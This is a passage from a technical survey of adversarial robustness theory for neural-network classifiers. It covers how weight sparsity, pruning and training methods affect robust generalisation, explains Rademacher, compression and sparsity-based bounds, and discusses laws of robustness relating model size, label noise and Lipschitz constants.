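The layer examples suggest that scattered zeros and missing neurons should have opposite effects under ℓ∞ attacks, and Barsbey and colleagues found some evidence of this. Adding an ℓ1 penalty on individual weights offset some of the harm from concentrating the weights in a few neurons. The penalty gave no such benefit against ℓ2 attacks when the concentration was in the singular values. Results from pruning individual weights therefore don't predict the effects of removing filters or lowering the rank.

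The same method can appear to improve or reduce robustness, depending on how it affects the size of the weights. The group lasso, the penalty usually used to remove neurons, shrinks all the weights as well as concentrating them in fewer neurons. With a ResNet-18, Barsbey and colleagues found that a very weak group lasso improved robustness and a stronger one reduced it. Someone who tried only weak penalties would have concluded that structured sparsity helps. When they increased the learning rate without any sparsity penalty, robustness also improved at first, but the benefit disappeared once the weights became concentrated in fewer neurons.

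The choice of attack can affect measured robustness as much as the choice of network. A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed by TwinRep had a robust accuracy of 49.3% in the original PGD evaluation, but 42.9% under AutoAttack. That difference is larger than the gap between TwinRep and any method ranked above it at that sparsity. The improvements that Guo and colleagues and Savostianova and colleagues measured under one-step attacks could easily be overestimated by a similar amount or more.

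Studies also differ in what they compare pruned networks with. Guo and colleagues used dense networks that had no defence, while most work on adversarial pruning uses other pruned networks. A method can therefore rank first for robustness among methods that remove 99% of the weights and still produce a network that is easier to attack than the original.

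## Does sparsity help robustness carry over to unseen data?

Adversarial training perturbs only the training images, and the robustness it produces often doesn't carry over to new ones. Several theorems suggest that sparse weights reduce this drop in robustness under ℓ∞ attacks if a sparse classifier suits the task. Most of their guarantees are too loose to predict how a real network will perform.

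### The robust generalisation gap

The robust generalisation gap is the difference between a model's robust error on test data and on training data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of an adversarially trained ResNet with about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images. This gap of 49 percentage points is far larger than the usual gap in ordinary accuracy.

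A network can be more robust on training images than on unseen ones because adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images but doesn't directly control where it lies elsewhere. Network A, from Vardi and colleagues, is an extreme case. It has one neuron for each training example and withstands large perturbations to those examples. On an input unlike any of them, every neuron is off and the score is zero.

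More data narrows the gap, but robustness may require much more data than accuracy does. Yin and colleagues cite a theorem by Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers about two well-separated Gaussian classes in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough to learn an accurate classifier, whatever d is, but learning one that is robust to ℓ∞ attacks takes a number that grows as √d.

### Fitting random labels

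Suppose we toss a coin for every training example and ask a class of classifiers to match the results. If some classifier in the class can match any sequence of tosses, a good fit to the real labels tells us little, since it could be pure memorisation. Rademacher complexity measures this ability. For functions f and n examples z_1, …, z_n, it is

R = (1/n) × the average over random signs σ of [ the maximum over f of Σ σ_i f(z_i) ],

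where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For functions with values ±1, R is 1 if the class can match every sequence and 0 if it contains only one function.

Now let f be the loss of a classifier, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.017, so the guarantee depends mostly on R. The theorem also covers attacks if we replace each loss with the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. The robust gap is then small when the complexity of these worst-case losses is small.

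### Where the dimension factor comes from

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues calculated how much an ℓ∞ attack adds to the complexity. Suppose the weights must satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W. By the dual-norm identity, the worst-case margin on example i is y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖_1. Multiplying by the random signs and adding up gives

w·(Σ σ_i y_i x_i) − ε(Σ σ_i)‖w‖_1.

The first part is already present without an attack. The second depends on w only through its ℓ1 norm. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and it is negative about half the time. When it is negative, a classifier matches the signs better by having a larger ℓ1 norm. The largest ℓ1 norm that the limit allows is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and equal weights on all d coordinates achieve it. After division by n, the attack therefore adds at most

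εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

For images with 784 pixels, the factor d^(1/q) is 28 if the limit is on the ℓ2 norm and 1 if it is on the ℓ1 norm. Yin and colleagues also prove that the robust complexity is at least as large as the ordinary complexity and at least a constant fraction of the extra term containing this factor, so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on dimension.

The advantage of an ℓ1 limit depends on setting the same limit W on both norms. A classifier with 784 equal weights and an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28. Including it in the class requires raising the ℓ1 limit to 28, which removes the advantage. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps only when a classifier with a small ℓ1 norm can do the task.

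Daniel Cullina and co-workers proved, however, that another measure of complexity, the VC dimension, doesn't increase under attack for linear classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It already grows with the number of input coordinates when there is no attack, so it can't show whether an attack introduces such growth.

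For ReLU networks with a limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms, Yin and colleagues prove that the robust complexity is at least of order ε√(d/n). Known bounds on the ordinary complexity grow only logarithmically with the dimension, though they also require a limit on another norm of each layer. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues avoid the √d factor by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. This result uses a stricter loss, computed from a provable upper bound on the effect of an attack.

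They tested the theory on MNIST with linear classifiers, using only 1,000 training images so that the gap would be easy to see. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights narrowed the gap, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on the full dataset and attacked with PGD. However, a strong penalty can narrow the gap simply by lowering robust accuracy on the training images, so a narrower gap doesn't by itself mean the classifier does better on new images.

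In another experiment, the gap widened as the number of pixels rose from 196 to 784 and then to 3,136. Each enlargement replaced every pixel with four pixels of half its value, which preserves the image's ℓ2 norm. The limit ε stayed the same, so each enlargement doubled the attack's strength relative to the pixel values. For a linear classifier with no penalty, training on images enlarged once is equivalent to training on the originals with twice the ε. The result supports the theory, but it can't separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack.

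### When the task itself is sparse or dense

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out when a small ℓ1 norm should help. They assume that some linear classifier w\* labels every input correctly, even under attack. They then bound the robust error of the classifier that has the largest robust margin on the training set for a given ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. With m training examples and an ℓ∞ attack, and leaving out a term common to both, the bounds are

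- ℓ1: (‖x‖_∞·‖w\*‖_1·√(2 log 2d) + ε‖w\*‖_1) / (2√m)
- ℓ2: (‖x‖_2·‖w\*‖_2 + ε‖w\*‖_2·√d) / (2√m)

where the norms of x are the largest in the training set. To see what this implies, suppose there are 512 coordinates, every non-zero entry has size 1, and "sparse" means four non-zero entries. The numerators are then:

| True classifier | Inputs | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | **15 + 4ε** | 45 + 45ε |
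| Sparse | Sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | **512 + 512ε** |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | **45 + 512ε** |

If the true classifier is sparse and the inputs are dense, the ℓ1 bound is lower with or without an attack. If both are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is lower until ε reaches about 0.26, after which the ℓ1 bound is lower. If the true classifier is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is far lower for small ε. So a small ℓ1 norm isn't always the better choice, even against ℓ∞ attacks.

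When both are dense, the attack terms are equal and the other terms differ only by the logarithmic factor. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore expected the two kinds of classifier to perform about equally well under larger attacks. For 1,024 examples, dividing the table's entries by 64 leaves both bounds for this case well above 1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bounds are useful here only for comparing methods.

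### Gradient descent and coordinate descent

The choice of norm matters even without a penalty, because training methods have implicit biases. Suriya Gunasekar and co-workers had already linked each method to a norm for ordinary training. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a corresponding result for adversarial training of linear classifiers, assuming an exponential loss, infinitely small steps and data that some classifier can separate under attack. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that give every attacked training example a margin of at least 1. Coordinate descent does the same for the ℓ1 norm.

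The architecture can also produce a bias towards small ℓ1 norms. In a "diagonal" network, each weight of a linear classifier is the difference of two squares, u² − v². For a positive weight w, the choice with the smallest ℓ2 norm is u = √w and v = 0, which adds w to the squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm in u and v therefore has the smallest ℓ1 norm in the classifier's weights. Gradient descent provably converges to a stationary point of this norm-minimization problem, though not necessarily to the minimum.

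Tsilivis and colleagues compared the three approaches on synthetic data with 512 dimensions. When both the true classifier and the inputs were dense, all three had similar gaps after ordinary training. After adversarial training with few examples, gradient descent's robust gap was more than 20 percentage points larger than those of the two methods biased towards small ℓ1 norms. All the methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data in this case, so a smaller gap meant higher robust accuracy on new data.

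The bounds did not predict such a large difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. The attacks were probably also stronger when the training set had few examples, because ε was a fraction of the largest value at which a linear classifier could still fit the training set perfectly, and that value is generally larger with fewer examples. Each comparison between methods used the same ε, though, so the stronger attacks don't explain the advantage over gradient descent.

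When the true classifier was sparse and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already better without an attack, and adversarial training increased their lead. When the true classifier was dense and the inputs were very sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage under some attacks. These results broadly match the table.

The advantage of coordinate descent grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of its maximum, and eventually shrank. At the maximum, all the methods have the same solutions. This is because adversarial training is equivalent to minimising the method's own norm plus a multiple of ‖w‖_1 that grows with ε, so a strong enough attack pushes even gradient descent towards a small ℓ1 norm.

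Better robustness to attacks didn't always come with better ordinary accuracy. In the fully dense case, with ε at half its maximum, coordinate descent had a smaller gap than gradient descent under attack but a larger one on unaltered inputs.

### Bounds from compressing the weights

A network can have a small ℓ1 norm without any of its weights being exactly zero. Compression bounds use sparsity more directly, by replacing the trained network with a simpler one that behaves almost identically on the training set. If the simpler network comes from a finite list of N possibilities, its error on m training examples estimates its true error to within about √(log N/m). The log N appears because the guarantee has to hold for every network on the list at once. When only a few of the trained network's weights are important, the list can be short, which makes the bound tighter.

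Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, apply this idea to ℓ∞ attacks. In place of all the weights of a linear classifier, they count its effective sparsity,

(Σ √|w_i|)² / Σ |w_i|.

A vector with s equal weights and zeros elsewhere has an effective sparsity of exactly s. Small weights add little to it. For example, a vector with one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.0001 has an effective sparsity of about 4. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, the classifier that used only the ten strong pixels has an effective sparsity of 10, while the one with weights equal to the signal has 743.

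If γ is the margin that the classifier must keep under attack and its ℓ1 norm is 1, the robust gap is at most of order

√((1 + ε) × effective sparsity / (γm)),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of input coordinates appears only in those factors. Balda and colleagues can also avoid the dimension without assuming effective sparsity, by keeping each weight at random with a probability proportional to its size. But that bound shrinks only as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

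For a network, the bound uses two counts per layer. One is the effective sparsity of each neuron's incoming weights. The other, effective joint sparsity, is the sum of the neurons' ℓ1 norms divided by the largest of them, so it is small when a few neurons have much larger norms than the rest. The bound depends on the square root of the product of the two counts, summed over layers.

However, the bound is too loose to be informative for a typical network. Consider a three-layer network trained on 60,000 MNIST images, with both counts assumed to be only 10 in every layer, which is generous to the bound. The theorem rescales each layer so that all scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits γ to at most 1. Even with γ = 1 and an attack of size 0.2, the bound on the gap is about 2.8, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also applies to the compressed network, not the original.

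Balda and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST and introduced adversarial examples halfway through. The bound, both counts and the measured robust error then began to fall. They concluded that sparsity improves both robustness and generalisation, but they didn't change sparsity independently, so adversarial training could have reduced the counts and the error separately. Langenberg and colleagues' experiments with penalties for sparse, low-rank weights come closer to testing sparsity itself.

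### Counting only the neurons that might switch on

Muthukumar and Sulam use activation sparsity to derive another kind of bound. They extend the idea behind their sparse local Lipschitz certificate from changes in the input to changes in the weights. If a neuron stays off when an attacker perturbs the input and the weights also change slightly, it can't affect how much the scores change.

Their bound on the robust gap has two main terms, one measuring how many different networks the class contains and the other how sensitive the scores are to small changes in the weights. Sparsity lets the sensitivity term use bounds on the norms of the weight matrices left after deleting neurons that stay off, instead of the norms of the full matrices. The attack size appears only in this term, which shrinks as 1/m, whereas in earlier robust bounds it appeared in terms that shrink more slowly, as 1/√m.

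The method requires an additional unlabelled dataset as large as the training set to choose how many neurons to delete in each layer. In the reported measurements on networks with one hidden layer, the reduction in sensitivity was greatest for wide networks. The reduction disappeared for large attacks because no neurons were guaranteed to stay off.

The other term still depends on the total number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs has 647,000 weights. With 55,000 training images, this term alone is above 2.4, so the bound is uninformative. Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge this problem for networks with many more weights than training examples and conjecture that a different proof technique could remove it.

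Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora earlier proved a similar bound for supervised sparse coding. The bound relies on the encoder gap to keep zero coefficients at zero. Sparsity again reduces the sensitivity, but the bound must also cover every possible dictionary. With 784 pixels and 784 patterns, a dictionary has 614,656 entries, so MNIST is again too small for the bound to be informative.

*Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023), also by Muthukumar and Sulam, bases its bounds on the network's reduced effective size for each input. In some settings, these bounds are informative even for networks with more weights than training examples. But they only cover error on unaltered inputs, and neurons that are inactive on those inputs may become active under attack.

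### Robust overfitting and sparse training

During adversarial training, robust error on test data often falls at first and then rises, even though robust error on the training data keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting. It widens the gap between the two errors, but the gap can already be large before overfitting begins.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FlyingBird, tested whether two kinds of sparse training reduce the robust generalisation gap and robust overfitting. The first finds a sparse subnetwork early and keeps its pattern of zeros fixed during adversarial training. The second keeps the same share of zeros but lets the pattern change. Both narrowed the gap and reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

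A sparse network may have a narrower gap between robust training and test accuracy because it can't memorise the training images as well. If robust training accuracy falls from 96% to 70% while robust test accuracy stays at 47%, the gap falls from 49 points to 23, but the network is no more robust on new images. Robust test accuracy is therefore the more important figure. In later AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10 by Piras and colleagues, a FlyingBird ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed was three percentage points less robust than the dense one that HARP started from. The two networks were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no evidence that sparsity raised robust accuracy on new images.

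Tsilivis and colleagues found that the training method can also affect robust overfitting. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s on small subsets of MNIST, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.2. Sign gradient descent avoided robust overfitting, but ordinary gradient descent didn't. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent was 4.11 percentage points better on the test images, averaged over three runs.

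A bias towards small ℓ1 norms can't easily explain this, because in a linear classifier sign gradient descent favours weights of equal size. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better than sign gradient descent, and its advantage grew with larger perturbations and fewer training images. The training method clearly matters in these networks, but the linear theory doesn't predict which method will do better.

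### Why sparse methods can be unstable and still generalise

The instability theorem of Xu and colleagues seems to conflict with the claim that sparsity helps generalisation. Under the theorem, a sparse method is not uniformly stable if it can drop one of two identical features, as the Lasso does. A method is uniformly stable if replacing one training example has only a small effect on the loss for every possible input, and that effect shrinks as the training set grows. Uniform stability guarantees a small generalisation gap.

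Suppose the inputs have two features that both equal the label, so every training example is (1, 1) with label 1 or (−1, −1) with label −1. Changing one example to (1, 0.9), labelled 1, makes the first feature fit slightly better, so the Lasso puts all its weight there, giving approximately (1, 0). Changing it to (0.9, 1) instead gives approximately (0, 1). The two classifiers make opposite predictions on the input (1, −1), however many other training examples there are. A penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm would give both features nearly equal weight in either case.

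But this data source never produces the input (1, −1). Uniform stability is defined over every possible input, while a generalisation bound covers only inputs from the same source as the training data and small perturbations of them. Both classifiers are accurate on those inputs. They also have the same ℓ1 norm, so at (1, 1) neither classifier's prediction changes under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1.

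Uniform stability is sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The bound of Yin and colleagues holds simultaneously for every classifier with a small enough ℓ1 norm, so it still applies if replacing one training example makes training switch from one such classifier to another. Compression bounds likewise hold for every network the compression scheme can produce.

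## Does robustness need a larger model than accuracy alone?

On some tasks a sparse or simple classifier can be robust, but on others every robust classifier must be more complex than the simplest accurate one. Other theorems, known as "laws of robustness", show that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than to fit them at all. These theorems apply only to models that fit some of the noise in their training labels, so they don't show that robustness always requires a large model, though people often read them that way.

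### When rounding makes the difference

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and independently matches the label with probability 0.51. If there are 40,000 coordinates, their sum averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 200, so a linear classifier that adds them up is wrong only about three times in 100,000. Random noise of up to 0.5 on every coordinate barely matters, since it raises the standard deviation only to about 208.

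An ℓ∞ attack of the same size shifts the sum by 20,000, and an attack slightly larger than 0.02 is enough to flip a typical input. Other linear weights can't solve the problem because, by the dual-norm identity, an attack of size ε removes ε‖w‖_1 from the margin, while the average margin is at most 0.02‖w‖_1. A classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands any change smaller than 1 but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a positive constant, however many coordinates there are.

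The robust solution is to round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding. For attacks of up to 0.5, a ReLU network can do this with two neurons per coordinate:

ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1.

This equals 1 when x is at least 0.5 and −1 when x is at most −0.5. The network needs 80,000 hidden neurons, while the linear classifier needed none, which is a modest increase in size.

In another of Nakkiran's tasks, robustness requires an exponentially larger model than accuracy alone. The input contains a string z of n bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no fast algorithm can predict better than chance. One extra coordinate is 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a classifier can achieve perfect accuracy by reading only that coordinate. But an attack of size 0.1 can set it to zero for both classes, and the classifier then has to compute g from z. If g is a random function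 of 100 bits, this requires a lookup table with about 10³⁰ entries. A more elaborate version spreads the information about the label over many coordinates, so that random noise can't hide it.

Nakkiran designed both tasks to prove that such gaps are possible and acknowledges that a function as hard as g is unlikely to occur in nature. The tasks also suggest why robust networks tend to be less accurate. Even when the data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust, the set of classifiers people search may not contain one.

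### The universal law of robustness

The best-known general result concerns noisy labels. Let σ² be the average variance of the label given the input. No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a model whose training error is below σ² has fitted some of the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d input coordinates and a class of models with p parameters. They prove that, with high probability, every model in the class with a training error of at most σ² − a has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

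(a/σ) · √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithms. The inputs have a typical length of about 1.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a model needs that many parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of order one. With 10 million parameters, the constant would be at least about 4. With 50,000 parameters, one per example, it would be at least about 55.

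The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly.

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. In high dimensions, f is almost constant. At a random input, it differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the input distribution and is about 1 for a sphere.
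2. The average can't be close to both +1 and −1. At least one label is 1 or more away from it, so f takes that value at a random input with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)).
3. About half of the n examples have that label. The chance that f fits all of them is therefore roughly exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
4. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times larger. It remains tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². Rounding p bounded parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite list of functions, with log N equal to p times a logarithm. Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

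When the labels contain signal as well as noise, a model whose training error is below the noise level must make predictions that correlate with the noise. The same argument limits how strongly a smooth function's predictions can correlate with it.

The law can't be improved much, because a simple construction nearly matches it. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so we can put a bump of radius ½ around each training input, whose height is that input's label. The bumps don't overlap, and the function's Lipschitz constant is about 2. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its height, so n bumps need n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto 500 dimensions first would reduce the count for CIFAR-10 to about 25 million, but it would bring the points closer together and make the slopes about 2.5 times as steep. Like network A from Vardi and colleagues,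 these functions memorise the training set and are zero almost everywhere else.

### What the law assumes

The law requires label noise. Without it, the labels might follow a smooth rule that a small model can compute exactly, and no lower bound of this kind could hold. The law also applies only when the model's training error is below the noise level, so stopping training early enough avoids it. The noise level of a real dataset is rarely known. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating it as the error that good models still make, a few per cent on MNIST, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem.

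The law applies only if the inputs are concentrated in the sense of the first step, or come from a mixture of a limited number of concentrated distributions. For inputs on some curved surfaces, it holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d. If the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is 32, as estimated, this reduces nd from 154 million to 1.6 million. Without concentration, the factor d can disappear. For arbitrary bounded inputs, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p) for models with bounded weights and n^(1/d) for any model. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is too small to restrict models in practice.

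The law holds only if the weights are also bounded, though the bound may grow polynomially with n and d. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights.

The law also applies only to the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A large constant may therefore be a poor guide to the slope near a typical image, as with the earlier network whose constant was one million.

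Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For an intrinsic dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it suggests 10 to 100 billion, while networks trained for robustness at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, with good reason. The experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 slopes. The range of plausible dimensions is also so wide that many different results would be consistent with the law.

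### Counting kinks instead of weights

For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, p is about md, so the law becomes √(n/m). Robust fitting then takes about one neuron per example. Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured that this law holds however large the weights are. Shmalo proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026). The proof covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks when the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian or a sphere in at least three dimensions.

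Shmalo counts the functions the network can compute, because rounding the weights to a grid doesn't work when they can be arbitrarily large. Each neuron's kink lies on a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel. If the slope never exceeds L, crossing a kink changes it by at most 2L. We can therefore rewrite the function with one term per hyperplane and bounded coefficients, however large the original weights were.

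This also gives a version in which the number of neurons doesn't matter. If the function has k distinct kink hyperplanes, with k at most n, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

a · √(n / ((k + 1) · log((k + 1)nd/a))),

leaving out constants. A network with a million neurons whose kinks all lie on 100 hyperplanes therefore has the same lower bound as a network with 100 neurons. With the CIFAR-10 dimensions and a = 1, the square root would be about 22 without the logarithm and is about 4.6 with it.

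The theorem directly limits one of the six kinds of simplicity, plain decision functions. A two-layer network with few kinks can't fit many noisy labels without becoming steep. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, and Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer example shows it can't extend to them without some limit on the weights.

### Other losses, other data and average distances

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the universal law from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and to models with K outputs. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of K. For squared error, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) reduces that factor to √K, which is about 3.2 instead of 10 for ten classes, and removes it when the noise doesn't depend on the input.

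Peter also relaxes the assumptions about the data. The rate √(nd/p) still holds when the inputs are less tightly concentrated, when some parts of a mixture are more concentrated than others, and when each input depends on the one before it, as in a Markov chain. These results need additional conditions on the sample size, and some limit how large p can be relative to n.

A law about average robustness would be more relevant to classifiers than one about the steepest slope. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose even the best classifier in a finite class makes some errors, and another classifier's training error is well below that level. If p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and is at least n, the average distance is at most of order

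√(p/(nd)),

with a minimum of about 1/√d that applies however small p is. With one parameter per example and 3,072 coordinates, that is about 0.018 on a scale where two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart. An average distance of order one again takes about nd parameters.

This proof needs a connected input space and a decision region that includes its own boundary. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues obtain only p/(n√d), which would reduce the requirement from 154 million parameters to about 2.8 million. For networks with continuous weights, they prove a similar law for the average certified radius from the margin certificate (the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant).

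They also trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached 99%. The average distance at which their attacks succeeded rose with width and then levelled off. The direction of this trend fits the law, but the experiments don't test its rate, and a stronger attack might find shorter distances. The networks also differ from those people use for robustness, since the fully connected ones had a test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10.

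### How many parameters does a sparse network have?

Pruning 95% of the weights seems to divide p by 20, which would raise the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 4.5. But the positions of the remaining weights can also carry information. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, prove a version of the law in which the parameter count is, up to logarithms,

remaining weights + I(mask; data).

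The mask lists which weights survive, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the training data reveal about the mask.

Suppose a network has a million weights and we keep 50,000 of them. If we choose which to keep at random before looking at the data, the mask contributes nothing and the count is 50,000. If we use the data to choose, the mask can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of possible masks, which is about 286,000 bits, so the count could be as high as 336,000. If we keep 10,000 weights instead, the mask's limit is about 81,000 bits, so it could contribute eight times as much as the weights.

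Two networks with equally many zeros can therefore have different lower bounds. But Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that for models with at most s non-zero weights out of p, the law holds with s·log p in place of p, so choosing which weights are non-zero gains only a logarithmic factor. They point out that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can't avoid the law either.

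Kumar and colleagues use the theorem to explain why people have struggled to find good sparse networks without first training the dense one. They couldn't measure the mutual information in realistic networks, so they measured how much noisy data each pruned network could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks produced by repeatedly training, pruning and resetting the weights memorised more than networks pruned before training. This supports their account of capacity, but they didn't test the networks' robustness to attack.

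Kumar and colleagues point out that more information in the mask doesn't guarantee a smoother network. For example, storing a copy of the training data in the pattern of zeros would add information without improving the network. Their law limits how smooth a sparse network can be, but the measured effects of pruning also depend on how large the remaining weights become.

### Exponential size for robustness on new inputs

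The laws so far concern the training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, ask how large a ReLU network must be to classify new inputs robustly. They assume that the two classes are well separated, so some robust classifier exists. About Nd parameters are enough for perfect robust accuracy on N training examples of dimension d. Low robust error on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly.

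A counting argument shows how robustness can require a much larger model than accuracy alone. Suppose a grid lies on a hyperplane through the input space, with three positions along each axis, and each grid site has either a positive point slightly above the hyperplane or a negative point slightly below it. The hyperplane separates the classes, and points in different classes are far apart. But a perturbation just longer than a point's distance from the hyperplane can move it across, so a robust classifier's boundary must bend below the positive points and above the negative ones. With 784 coordinates there are 3⁷⁸³ sites, or about 10³⁷³, and each can hold a point of either class. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so for some arrangements a robust network needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension.

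If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required model size grows exponentially with k instead of the input dimension d. A classifier that needed a separate parameter for every cell of width 0.1 would need 10⁷⁸⁴ parameters in 784 dimensions but 10¹⁵ in 15 dimensions, which may still be too many.

These lower bounds apply to the worst arrangement of the classes, in which the class at one site gives no information about the classes at neighbouring sites. Structured data can be far easier: in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, one neuron per cluster is enough for a robust classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power explains the low robust test accuracy of real networks. The theorem doesn't establish this, because nobody knows how close natural images are to the worst case. Some CIFAR-10 networks reach about 75% robust accuracy, which suggests that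 images are much more regular than the grid.

### The cost of fitting noise

Fitting noise may make even a very large model less robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study regression with labels equal to a smooth function plus random noise. On unattacked inputs, the error of a model that fits every label exactly can be within a constant factor of the error of the best method that doesn't. Such a model can follow the smooth function almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each noisy example, and these spikes hardly affect the average error.

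An attacker can move a new input onto a spike. Peng and Yang prove that this adds an unavoidable term to the best achievable error under attack, equal to the average over inputs x of

the expected maximum of (|noise| − δ)² over training examples within reach of x.

δ is the largest error allowed on each training label, and examples with noise below δ contribute zero to the term. If δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n), the term is negligible. If δ stays bounded as n grows, the damage can be severe, and changing the architecture cannot prevent it.

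More data can make a model less robust if it fits every noisy example exactly, because the attacker has more spikes to choose from. Suppose the inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the attacker can move them by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, about 20 are within reach, and the largest noise among them is typically 2.2 standard deviations. With 100,000 examples, about 2,000 are within reach, and the largest noise is about 3.6 standard deviations.

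Simulations with one input variable and 80 training examples showed the same pattern. The median squared errors for one of the test functions were:

| Method | No attack | Attack of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no requirement to fit the labels | **0.072** | **0.158** |
| The same, within about 0.9 of every label | **0.072** | 0.203 |
| The same, within 0.3 of every label | **0.072** | 0.489 |
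| Local method that fits every label exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer ReLU network that fits every label with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack, so their differences under attack come from how closely they fit the noise. The network is much less accurate than the other three, even without an attack, and its results varied widely between runs.

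The extra term matters much less in high dimensions. An attack that changes each of 32 evenly spread coordinates by up to 0.1 can reach only about 4 × 10⁻²³ of the input space, so even with 50,000 training examples, there would almost never be a spike within reach. Spikes of this kind therefore can't explain why tiny perturbations fool image classifiers. Real networks could still be fragile for other reasons, such as much wider distortions around noisy examples.

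Fitting noise smoothly doesn't solve the problem on new data either, because a smooth model can be robust on its training set and still have a large error on new labels. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a model with training error e and Lipschitz constant L, an ℓ2 attack of size ρ can raise the training error to at most (√e + Lρ)². With e = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.09. If the noise level is 0.25, the error on new data is at least 0.25 with or without an attack, so the robust generalisation gap is at least 0.16.

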